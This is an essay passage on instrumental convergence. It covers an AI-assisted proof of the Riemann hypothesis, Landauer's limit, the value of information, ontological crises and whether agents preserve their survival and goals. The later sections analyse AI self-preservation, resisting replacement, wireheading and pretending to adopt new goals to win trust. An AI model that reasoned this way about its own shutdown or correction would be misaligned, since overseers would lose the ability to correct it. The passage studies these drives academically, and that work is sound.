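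*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. By his account, he guided Claude to a comparable situation in the full problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that the work involved months of repeated, expert-guided sessions.

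So an AI could help to settle the hypothesis without a planet of computers. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much compute the AI used, and argues that computing power was central to the result. That may well be true, but without a figure nobody can tell how much of the success came from hardware and how much from better ideas. We know only that the AI used no more compute than an AI company could run in 2026.

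An agent facing the problem in advance would not have known that limit. According to Mowshowitz, the forecasting site Metaculus projected a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Claude itself, when asked, put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. A single-minded agent with estimates like these might have prepared for a much longer search than it needed. But it could also have tried the computers it already had first. That would have been the better plan, even for an agent that cared only about the proof, unless delay was very harmful to its goal or the planet was very easy to take over.

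We can learn much less about motives from the November proof. Claude had no way of converting the Earth, so the fact that it didn't is not evidence that it wouldn't have if it could. An earlier attempt is slightly better evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found a related result along the way. Claude volunteered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. That doesn't look like the behavior of an agent with a single overriding goal, though such an agent might do the same if cooperating with mathematicians was its best route to a proof.

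Even after finishing the proof, Minsky's machine could keep checking its work, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. In the real case, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of these programs come with their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Williams concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Another check would therefore be worth very little.

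An agent whose goal was to make people understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true would have much more left to do. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written proof is about 60,000 pages long.

The thought experiment also works better with a statement that has no proof. The search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could end because the hypothesis turned out to be true and provable. A search for a proof that doesn't exist can never succeed, so an agent that could not rule out a proof, and had no better use for its computers, would never have a reason to switch them off.

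In remarks Mowshowitz also quotes, Yudkowsky worries about the result because he expects the methods behind it to generalize to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. Williams replies that the methods may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, but he also thinks the result resembles the mathematical optimization used to improve AI models. If Yudkowsky is right, returns on cognitive reinvestment could be high for systems that are already good at mathematics.

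### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics sets a limit on how much computing an agent can get from a given supply of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, it is about 110 times lower. Present-day computers use far more energy per bit than either limit.

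The limit depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up, so an agent can't get round it by putting its computer in a refrigerator. Moving the heat from the refrigerator into the warmer surroundings takes at least as much energy as the colder computer saves.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, not to calculation itself. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can, in principle, do any calculation in reversible steps, which preserve enough information to be run backwards. But even a reversible computer makes occasional errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

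Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic based their case for gathering energy early and computing late on this limit. Their factor of 10³⁰ comes from the cooling of the radiation that fills space. As the universe expands, the temperature of that radiation should approach a minimum of roughly 10⁻³⁰ K over more than a trillion years. The factor applies only if an agent's waste heat has to end up in that radiation. They suggested that nobody has seen any aliens because the aliens might be waiting for the universe to cool.

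Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel answered them in a 2019 comment on the paper. They argue that the waste can go somewhere other than the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves a bit's worth of disorder somewhere else, and the universe today is full of things that can absorb it because they are far less disordered than they could be. One bit's worth of their remaining order is enough to erase one bit, whatever the temperature.

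A box of gas shows why the temperature drops out. Suppose all N molecules are in the left half of the box. If the agent lets the gas expand slowly to fill the box, at temperature T, the gas can do this much work:

N × k × T × ln 2

Erasing a bit at the same temperature takes k × T × ln 2 of energy, so the expansion provides enough work to erase N bits. At a lower temperature each erasure takes less energy, but the gas also does proportionally less work, so the agent still gets N erasures and gains nothing by waiting.

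This reply is convincing about the universe as it is now. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel concede that the background may be the only place left for waste in the distant future, but an agent doesn't have to postpone its calculations until then. Their argument doesn't weaken the case for gathering energy early.

Even if Sandberg and his colleagues were right about the physics, few agents would have reason to wait. The gain from waiting comes from the universe cooling by about 6 parts in 100 billion per year. An agent that discounts the future faster than that, or runs a greater yearly risk of losing everything it has stored, should compute sooner. So should an agent that needs the answers in order to act. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has to design its probes before the galaxies it wants are out of reach.

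## Understanding physics and improving technology

A paperclip maximizer that wants to send probes to other galaxies must first learn how to build them. Many ambitious goals require similar knowledge, so people often list understanding physics and improving technology as convergent goals. But "understanding physics" can mean at least four things, and an agent might want one and have no use for another.

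| Kind of knowledge | A question a paperclip maker might ask |
|---|---|
| The fundamental laws | What does dark matter consist of? |
| The consequences of known laws | Which alloy makes the lightest wire that keeps its shape? |
| Measurements of its surroundings | How much iron does that hill contain? |
| Its own physical nature | Which power line feeds the computers it runs on? |

A prospector can find iron without knowing any quantum theory, and a theorist may have no idea where the nearest iron is.

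### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding without it. Suppose a factory's usual process always yields 50 units. A new process yields 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, so its average yield is 30. With nothing more to go on, the agent should use the old process and get 50. If research could tell it beforehand whether the new process works, it would switch in the 30% of cases where it does and keep the old process in the rest:

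0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65

Perfect knowledge raises the expected yield by 15, so an agent that will run the process once should pay up to 15 for it. If the same answer applies to a thousand factories, the agent should pay up to 15,000, although the research is no harder. As the title of *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) suggests, information is worth more to an agent that has more decisions to make with it, and those decisions don't have to be alike. Agents that use knowledge on a large scale therefore gain the most from research.

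Imperfect research can be worth much less. In this example, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 5, and one that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing. When the 70% test favours the new process, its chance of working rises only from 30% to 50%, which makes switching to it exactly as good as keeping the old one. When the test goes against the new process, the agent keeps the old one, as it would have done without the test.

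The agent may also be able to find out more easily by trying the new process once. On average the trial run yields 20 less than the old process, 30 instead of 50, but it brings an expected gain of 15 on every later run. A trial is therefore worthwhile if the agent plans three or more runs. Research beforehand gains only 35 more than a trial, however many runs follow, because it improves only the first run. Research gains the full 15 per run when the agent has to commit everything at once or can't wait for the result of a trial. For example, news of a design fault in probes sent to distant galaxies would take millions of years to get back.

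### Good's theorem and its conditions

The 70% test was worthless, but it would have done no harm if it were free, because the agent could have ignored it. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this idea in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

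The proof compares two ways of deciding. An agent that waits for the result can choose the best act for each possible result, while one that decides now has to choose a single act for all of them:

Σ P(result) × max EU(act | result) ≥ max Σ P(result) × EU(act | result)

The left side can't be smaller, because the agent that waits could always choose the same act whatever the result. (Tarsney uses this fact when he treats free information as a form of power.) The two sides are equal if one act is best under every result.

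Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out some of the conditions behind the theorem, and other philosophers have found more:

- **Finding out must not change the situation.** Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, he is sure that it's dry, because he lit it a little while ago to check.
- **The agent must expect to learn correctly and act on what it learns.** Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make her believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. She has no reason to want the experiment.
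- **The agent must not care about ignorance for its own sake.** The crime-novel reader in Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* does, and so refuses to learn who the villain is.
- **Other agents must not respond to what the agent knows.**

A used car sale shows how other agents can make information harmful. Suppose a car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 80 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 0 to the seller and 20 to the buyer. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth 40 on average to the seller and 60 to the buyer, so they can agree on a price of 50. Now suppose the seller inspects the car, and the buyer knows this but can't see the result. The seller won't sell a good car for less than 80, but would also sell a bad one at that price, so the buyer, who values the car at 60 on average, refuses to pay it. The seller keeps a good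 car, worth 80, or sells a bad one for about 10. The seller's average falls from 50 to 45, so the inspection leaves the seller worse off even if it's free.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) states more generally that information can lower expected utility when an agent's actions change the relative probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

Good's theorem strongly supports the claim that knowledge is useful to most agents. It gives much weaker support to the claim that most agents would pursue knowledge, because research takes time, energy and equipment. The rest of the argument depends on how the value of each kind of physical knowledge compares with the resources needed to acquire it.

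### Knowing one's surroundings and oneself

Measurement is the strongest candidate for a convergent goal. An agent that acts in the world has to know something about where things are, and a camera or a survey is often cheap. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of Good's result for agents that choose what to observe. In this version, an additional observation never lowers the expected value of the best action.

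Arbital's list of convergent strategies includes gathering evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses, but only if they call for different strategies. It also includes pointing more sensors at parts of the environment that are both relevant and unknown. An agent therefore doesn't need to measure everything. For example, if a paperclip maker is going to mine two hills anyway, and the order makes no difference, it has no use for a survey of which one holds more iron.

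The fourth kind of knowledge requires very little physics. An agent needs to know that its calculations happen in a particular building and stop if the power fails, but it doesn't need a theory of how electrons move through a chip. Without this knowledge, a paperclip maximizer might melt down its own computers for the metal. Arbital suggests that an agent confined to one computer could study its own code, consider what kinds of universe would be likely to contain such a program, and so infer facts about the people guarding it.

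Human writing includes plenty about computers, so a system trained on it should learn most of this knowledge with almost no extra effort. The knowledge is useful to nearly any agent whose choices can affect its hardware.

### Whether an agent needs new laws

Physics governs most of what an ambitious agent would want to improve. Better physics might provide more energy from each kilogram of fuel, lighter and stronger materials, faster factories, and computers that operate closer to Landauer's limit. It might also reveal how long matter lasts and how the universe will expand, which would matter to an agent with plans for the distant future. These are good reasons to want some kind of physical knowledge, but many of the improvements may not require discovering new physical laws.

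Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that people already completely know the laws underlying everyday life. These laws make up the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's account of gravity where gravity is weak. It is an effective field theory, which means it comes with a range of energies within which it should be accurate. Carroll puts the top of the tested range at about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. A chemical bond involves only a few electronvolts, and a fusion reaction between two forms of hydrogen releases about 2 × 10⁷ electronvolts.

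An undiscovered particle could still matter if it interacted with ordinary matter. But quantum field theory implies that colliding ordinary particles can create any such particle, and physicists have looked for them in accelerators. Those that remain undiscovered must be too heavy, too short-lived, too rare or too weakly interacting to noticeably affect everyday things. Carroll compares them with neutrinos, about 10²¹ of which pass through a person's body in a lifetime, with roughly one interacting with it.

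He concludes that the old link between fundamental physics and technology has largely disappeared. The last discovery in fundamental physics to find a technological use was arguably the pion, a particle found in 1947. Even quantum computers rely on laws that physicists have known for more than half a century. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change this, since a machine built from ordinary matter would also struggle to get hold of particles that hardly interact with it.

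Carroll's argument has limits. His everyday world doesn't include black holes, the early universe, dark matter or dark energy. A paperclip maximizer with plans for distant galaxies might have to deal with all of these except the early universe. Carroll also acknowledges some loopholes, such as forces that depend on how a whole object is arranged. His claim about technology is a forecast, based partly on how hard it is to imagine uses for the particles that remain to be found.

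Energy production gives a rough idea of how much new physical laws could improve technology. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the energy in the hydrogen's mass. Under general relativity, matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release about 40%. Unless a new law overturned the conservation of energy, it could raise this to at most 100%, or two and a half times as much. That gain is much smaller than the gain from fusion to black holes, which known laws already allow.

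Even a small improvement in technology can be worth a great deal to an agent with an unbounded goal. If there is a one in a million chance that new physics would let a paperclip maximizer make 1% more than its 10⁵⁵ paperclips, and research would show whether it does, the answer is worth up to 10⁴⁷ paperclips. At a gram each, they would weigh as much as 50 trillion suns. An agent with an order for a thousand paperclips should put no resources into the same question, because existing machines can make them.

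Some questions in physics may be unanswerable with any realistic amount of resources. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) says that an experimental answer to the ultimate nature of quantum gravity is likely to be out of reach, but that physicists can make real predictions at ordinary energies without it. Other questions may not be urgent. An agent that wants a button to stay pressed forever would like to know whether protons eventually decay, which nobody knows yet. But experiments indicate that protons last for more than 10³⁴ years on average, so the agent has plenty of time to find out. The behaviour of dark energy is more urgent, because it determines which galaxies a probe can still reach and so where to send the first probes.

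Of the four kinds of knowledge, the case for convergence is therefore weakest for new fundamental laws. They are worth seeking if an agent's plans are so large that a tiny chance of a small improvement justifies an enormous experiment, or if its plans depend on conditions where the known laws may fail.

### Working out what the known laws allow

According to *Future Summary*, most physicists believe they know the laws of matter, but in practice they can deduce numerical consequences directly from those laws only in special, simple cases. Knowing the laws doesn't tell an engineer which alloy to use, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't make someone a good player.

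The difficulty grows very quickly with size. A full quantum description of 300 particles with two possible states each may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations to avoid this, but these can miss phenomena. In 1986, experimenters discovered a family of ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. The laws governing the electrons in these ceramics were already known, but nobody had derived this behavior from them, and theorists were still arguing about the explanation decades later.

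An agent can learn such consequences by experiment, by calculation or by a mixture of the two. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem also covers learning by thought alone, provided that the agent trusts the process. Roughly, its present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards. In the factory example, suppose the agent expects a long calculation to raise the chance that the new process works from 30% to 90%, with probability 0.25, or otherwise to lower it to 10%. The average is still 30%. After a favourable result the agent would switch and expect 90, and after an unfavourable one it would stay with 50:

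0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60

The calculation is worth 10, so the agent should do it if the computing time costs less than that.

The case for calling engineering knowledge convergent is much stronger than the case for knowledge of new fundamental laws. A better battery or a stronger fibre would help with a very wide range of physical projects, and even an agent that only calculates digits of pi could use better chips. Arbital's list of convergent strategies includes perfecting factory technology. According to Arbital, agents would also build general-purpose factories if the things they need share many manufacturing steps.

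The exceptions are agents whose goals are small, urgent or already easy to achieve, such as Gallow's milk-delivering agent.

### Asking someone who knows

Even when knowledge would help, an agent may not need to acquire it. Bostrom's exception for agents with reliable expert advice applies especially well to physics. Most phone users couldn't explain how a transistor works, and learning this would help them very little in using their phones.

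In the factory example, suppose the agent's own research costs 12 and gives a perfect answer, while an expert who already knows the answer charges 2. The agent expects 53 after doing the research and 63 after paying the expert. It wants the answer in both cases, but would choose to do the physics research itself only if no expert charged less.

The advice has to be reliable. We have seen that an adviser who is right 70% of the time would be worthless here, as would a salesman who recommends the new process whether or not it works. An agent whose goals conflict with those of the experts may also have to reveal its plans to get advice. Someone who asks a chemist how to make a nerve agent is unlikely to get an answer, and the police may investigate. So agents with unwelcome goals have more reason to do their own research than agents with acceptable ones.

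Experts also can't supply answers that nobody has found. An agent far ahead of everyone else would have to do original research or build other systems to do it. But for most agents in a world with many scientists, the convergent goal is access to useful knowledge, which may require money, trust or an internet connection more than a laboratory.

### Technological perfection

Bostrom calls the convergent goal of better technology "technological perfection". A new technology is worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh the resources and effort needed to get it, learn to use it and integrate it with what the agent already has.

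Suppose a factory makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and a new machine would make 1,100 but take 30 days to install, during which the factory makes nothing. The factory would need 330 days from the start of installation to make up the lost production. An agent with a deadline in 200 days should keep the old machine, even if the new one is free. Despite the word "perfection", the argument supports improving technology only as long as the agent gains more from the improvement than it gives up to make it.

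Whether a technology counts as an improvement also depends on who is judging. Bostrom's example is the mechanized loom, which made textile production more efficient but threatened to make handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose it. An AI system that earns its computing time by translating documents could have similar reasons to oppose a cheaper translation program.

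These conflicts matter much less to a singleton, since it has no rivals. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, probably including self-replicating probes and molecular nanotechnology, or some even better way of manufacturing things. But he also lists reasons why it might leave a technology undeveloped:

- It foresees no use for the technology.
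- The development would cost more than the technology is worth to it.
- One of its final goals rules out that kind of research.
- It isn't certain that it will remain stable, and the technology could threaten its stability or make a collapse worse.
- It has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

Bostrom illustrates the concern about stability with a world government that avoids developing tools that would help rebels, even if those tools had some good uses. The government might also avoid making weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, in case it collapsed and others got hold of them. A paperclip maximizer could have similar doubts about a probe that redesigns itself as it travels.

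A singleton has no competitors, so it would also lack one common reason for research. Governments and companies often develop a technology because they fear that a competitor will get it first. A world with several powerful agents could therefore produce some technologies, especially weapons, that none of them would have wanted alone.

### Curiosity and information wanted for use

An agent can estimate the value of information and investigate without any feeling for the subject. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes this point in response to the argument that an intelligent machine might learn things it has no plans to use, as people often do, because without curiosity it would miss facts whose value nobody could have foreseen. The article calls this argument a false dilemma, since enjoying discovery and never investigating anything are not the only options.

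In the essay's example, a curious person might dig in a patch of odd-looking dirt for no particular reason and find treasure. It's hard to see how a calculation could have justified digging. But an agent could notice that investigating oddities has often been useful, adopt a policy of checking them when that takes little effort, and so find the treasure too. Arbital allows for such a policy by recommending whatever might help with the many hypotheses that an agent isn't considering.

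These two kinds of agent would behave differently once they had learned enough. The essay describes a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe. When it expects almost no improvement from further trials, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. A curious agent would presumably keep trying new recipes.

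The essay also suggests that an AI with a basic drive for curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation of which observations are worth making. This is less clear for an agent with limited computing power, because estimating the value of every possible observation could take more effort than making the observations. Following a general liking for novelty might take less effort than those estimates. The essay acknowledges that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Experiments could test what AI agents investigate when they can choose their own projects.

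A machine that valued knowledge for its own sake might want to keep humans or other species around because they are interesting. An agent that wanted information purely as a means to other goals would have that reason only while it expected to learn something from them that could change its plans.

### When new physics doesn't fit the goal

Discoveries in physics can change how an agent pursues its goal, but they can also make the goal itself unclear. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology here is an agent's model of what the world contains. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning when the agent adopts a different model.

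De Blanc describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. After learning quantum physics, it may find that its new model contains no clearly defined atoms, or no atoms at all. It then has to work out what to keep constant before it can make plans.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent learns about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People want the room to be warm, and the reading is only a proxy that the agent might tamper with.

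He proposes translating the goal instead. The method looks for a mapping φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, and values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to:

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

Since one new state may correspond partly to several old ones, φ can assign probabilities to the old states, and the agent averages their values using those probabilities. To find a good mapping, the method also constructs one in the other direction. It chooses the pair so that translating a state into the other model, predicting what an action will do there and translating back gives nearly the same answer as predicting directly in the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

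De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers a fifth. The best mapping from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The middle position of the new corridor corresponded about half to the old second position and half to the old third. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, the same mapping would have given full value to the new second position and about half value to the middle, so even this small change can produce a goal that nobody chose.

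The method is ad hoc, as de Blanc says. It covers only models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He also leaves the philosophical problems open, including how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

An agent that foresees such a crisis might seem to have a reason to avoid learning physics. If it expects to translate its goals incorrectly, it may predict that learning the truth will lead it to pursue something it doesn't now want. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem assumes that the agent already has values for all the relevant outcomes.

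But staying ignorant doesn't make the old model true. Suppose an agent's model is wrong. Judged by the best translation of its goal, the agent will score 20 if it never finds out, 80 if it finds out and translates the goal well, and 0 if it finds out and translates the goal badly. Finding out is better as long as the chance of a bad translation is below 75%. The agent can improve its odds by working on methods of translation first, or by learning the new physics and delaying drastic action until it has decided what its goal means. De Blanc suggests that programmers could do some of this work by specifying a goal in one model and translating it into every other model before they switch the agent on.

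*Learning the Value of Value Learning* goes further and argues that refining one's values can have substantial expected benefits, even in strategic conflicts where ordinary information can do harm. Its agents are uncertain about what they value, so they can gain from thinking about it. An agent that is certain of its goal and cares only about what its old model describes would not see the benefit until that model failed.

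For most goals on the scale of everyday objects, the danger is probably small. Carroll's argument implies that everyday objects don't depend directly on whatever lies beneath the Core Theory, so a new theory of quantum gravity would change little about paperclips. Cosmology could be more of a problem for an unbounded goal. A paperclip maximizer that wanted the largest possible total might learn that the universe was infinite and already contained infinitely many paperclips. Making more would then not increase the total. The maximizer might decide to count only the paperclips it could affect, but its original goal would not require this.

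## Staying in existence and keeping the same goals

Computers, probes and knowledge of physics help an agent only if something keeps using them to pursue the agent's goal. The agent can do this itself if it survives and its goal stays the same, which is why Bostrom's list includes both survival and unchanged goals.

### What survival is worth

Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has, in many scenarios, a reason to stay in existence, because it can then act later to make success more likely. Humans usually value survival for its own sake as well. A designer could build a machine without that value, and it would still have the instrumental reason to survive.

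The strength of the reason depends on what would happen without the agent:

value of surviving = EU(survive) − EU(destroyed)

Suppose a machine's goal is for a bare hillside to become a wood. The chance of this is 90% if the machine keeps running and 20% if its owners scrap it, since seeds might still blow in from the next valley. If a wood counts as 1 and no wood as 0, the machine's survival is worth 0.7. But if the owners would replace it with a newer machine that has the same goal and an 85% chance of success, its survival is worth only 0.05. The old machine should then not resist replacement in any way that lowers the chance of a wood by more than 5 percentage points. If the newer machine had a 95% chance, the old one should let itself be replaced.

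LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme version, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger can control the universe. The weaker AI would have to hinder the stronger one, perhaps by using electricity that the stronger one would use better, because otherwise it would usually be worth keeping as a spare.

An agent may also run out of things to do. In a 2014 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher says that an AI benefits from preserving itself until it achieves its goal or is certain that the goal requires its destruction. Once the hillside is wooded, the machine is useful only for looking after the trees, much as Bostrom's agent is useful only for checking its paperclips once it has 32.

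Gallow gives the simplest counterexample, an agent whose only goal is to kill itself and which can do so immediately. But an agent whose goal includes its own end can still have reason to survive until then. A machine whose goal is to finish a ten-year survey and then shut down has good reason to survive for those ten years.

Although a destroyed agent makes no choices, Gallow's bias towards keeping options open can favour risking death, as his Russian roulette case shows. A plan to play ten rounds contains more choices than a plan to stop at once, so the bias favours playing, even though Sia has only about a 16% chance of surviving all ten. Gallow says that this bias is weaker, though still present, if Sia decides afresh each round. He also suggests that protecting the life of a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance than ending it, in which case the bias towards acts that leave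 less to chance would count slightly against survival.

These results concern goals drawn from every possible ranking of worlds, and many of those rankings don't depend on any work Sia has left to do. Survival matters much more to an agent with a long task that nobody else would take on. Most of the usual examples, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, are tasks of this kind.

### Copies and changed goals

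Suppose an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goal is to make paperclips is considering whether to make thumbtacks its goal instead. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) points out that the AGI can judge the two goals only by its present one. It will therefore compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and its present goal is likely to lead to more. This argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new, so the paperclip maker might well switch from steel to aluminium.

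Bostrom thinks keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Humans may find this odd because survival is usually one of our final goals. Software can move to another machine or make exact copies of itself, so a program may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. He imagines advanced programs that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their personalities, until they are more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. It might then make more sense to tell individuals apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories, and keeping those values would be a key part of surviving.

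Omohundro illustrates how badly a change of goals can turn out with an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Suppose there are 500 books in the world and the agent was going to print 1,000 more. After the change, it would not print the 1,000 and would try to burn the 500.

| What happens | Books at the end |
|---|---|
| The agent survives and still loves books | 1,500 |
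| Someone deletes the agent, but a copy takes over | 1,500 |
| Someone deletes the agent and all its copies | 500 |
| The agent survives but loses interest in books | 500 |
| The agent survives and burns every book | 0 |

Given its present goal, the agent should not mind being one copy rather than another. It should prefer deletion to becoming a book burner, because deletion only removes a helper, while a change of goals can also create an opponent. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AGI has adopted kinder goals but worries that its past self hid a mechanism to turn it back into a paperclip maximizer. It briefly considers destroying itself to prevent this, but decides the risk is too small and searches its own code instead.

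For some goals, an agent's own survival matters even if it can be copied. If a chess robot wants to win games itself, a copy's victories don't help it. Danaher writes in an IEET post that the need for survival depends heavily on the final goal, while the need to keep the goal does not. That contrast seems too strong. Once a machine whose goal is to cover a hillside with trees has done so, it gains as little from keeping that goal as from continuing to run, unless its new goal would lead it to cut down the trees.

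Adopting a goal that is easier to satisfy would not usually help an agent achieve its current one. Omohundro considers a chess robot that keeps a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to win games, changing the count achieves nothing. If its goal is to make the count as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly. People call this "wireheading", after rats that pressed a button to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. Miller and colleagues conclude that a machine that tampers with its counter still has the same goal, and that its designers were wrong about what that goal was.

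### Why random goals favour keeping them

Gallow tests the argument on Sia, an agent with randomly drawn goals. Sia first decides whether to keep or change its desires, then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, it will prefer *a* and take it.

If Sia cares only about which prize it gets, half of the possible Sias prefer *a*. They would get it either way, so they don't mind changing their desires. The other half prefer *b* and want to keep their desires, because otherwise they would later take *a*. No possible Sia strictly prefers to change.

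Gallow then allows Sia to care about the change itself. Changing leads to a single world, in which Sia has new desires and gets *a*. Keeping its desires lets Sia choose the better of two worlds, so it will change only if

D(changed, a) > max[D(kept, a), D(kept, b)]

Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If all three values come from the same distribution, each has a one in three chance of being the highest. Sia keeps its desires when either of the two prizes has the highest value, which happens two times out of three. With ten prizes instead of two, it keeps them ten times out of eleven.

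In this example, Sia knows which prize its new desires would favour. If they were equally likely to favour either, changing desires would be worth the average of two values. With values drawn from the same bell curve, Sia would then have about a 70% chance of keeping its desires.

The result arises because Sia would lose a choice. Sia would have the same reason to avoid a device that left its desires alone but forced it to take *a*. Changing Sia's desires also takes the choice away from the present Sia, because the later Sia would no longer pick the prize by the present Sia's standards.

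Gallow also describes a case in which an agent best achieves its goal by changing it. Sia has two buttons and wants to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing it replaces Sia's goal with that of pressing the right button as many times as possible, and pressing the right button switches the goal back. If Sia has eleven turns and starts with the left button, it will alternate and press the left button six times. If it pressed neither button, it would keep its original goal but never press the left button.

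Even so, Gallow calls desire preservation the "most plausible item" on Bostrom's list. He thinks the mechanism in the prize example applies to many other decisions, and he finds no comparable bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. He doesn't say how often it applies, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. He also doesn't think it shows that Sia would try to get rid of people, since they might threaten its desires but might also help to satisfy them.

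### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro names three circumstances in which an agent might want to change its utility function, all of which arise because the function is physically stored somewhere. Bostrom lists similar exceptions.

An agent may do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has a proof, it can safely forget the half of its goal that no longer applies. Omohundro thinks storage will rarely matter enough to justify this.

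An agent may also have goals about its own goals. Omohundro gives a deliberately obscure example, a utility function that counts how long the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. Bostrom gives a more natural one, an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. He compares this with people who decide to have a child. They may not like children much, but they expect to come to value the child for its own sake, and some may want to become people who care about someone in that way.

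The exception with the widest consequences involves conflict with other agents. Omohundro, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, says that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show its opponent the change. Carrying out the revenge might harm the agent, but an opponent that believes the desire is real may never attack.

The same method works for promises. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which Alice can be nice or mean to an AGI, and will be nice only if she expects a reward. Suppose the AGI gets 10 if she is nice and it withholds the reward, 6 if she is nice and it gives the reward, and 0 if she is mean. Once Alice has been nice, the AGI does better by breaking its promise. She can foresee this, so she is mean and the AGI gets 0. If the AGI had visibly given itself a penalty of 5 for breaking promises, breaking this one would be worth only 5 to it. Alice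 could then rely on the reward, and the AGI would get 6 instead of 0, even as measured by its old goal.

Danaher finds it odd that an agent would really change its goals to win people's trust. He expects it to keep its old goals and pretend to have new ones. Whether this works depends on how much others can see. Miller and colleagues argue for a real change only when other agents can at least partly observe the utility function. If Alice can read the AGI's code, pretending won't fool her. If she can't, pretending would gain the AGI as much as a real change, so it should keep its goals. A good reputation might also make Alice trust it, though Miller and colleagues note that this may not be enough when the AGI could gain a lot from a single betrayal.

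Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goals, because it doesn't need to win anyone's trust. They expect an agent with a few strong rivals to change its goals somewhat, and one competing with many equals on the edge of survival to give up almost its entire original goal. Their support for this last prediction is mainly a fictional story, but it is plausible that agents facing less competition would have more reason to keep their goals.

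### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). They argue that the convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, and that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality.

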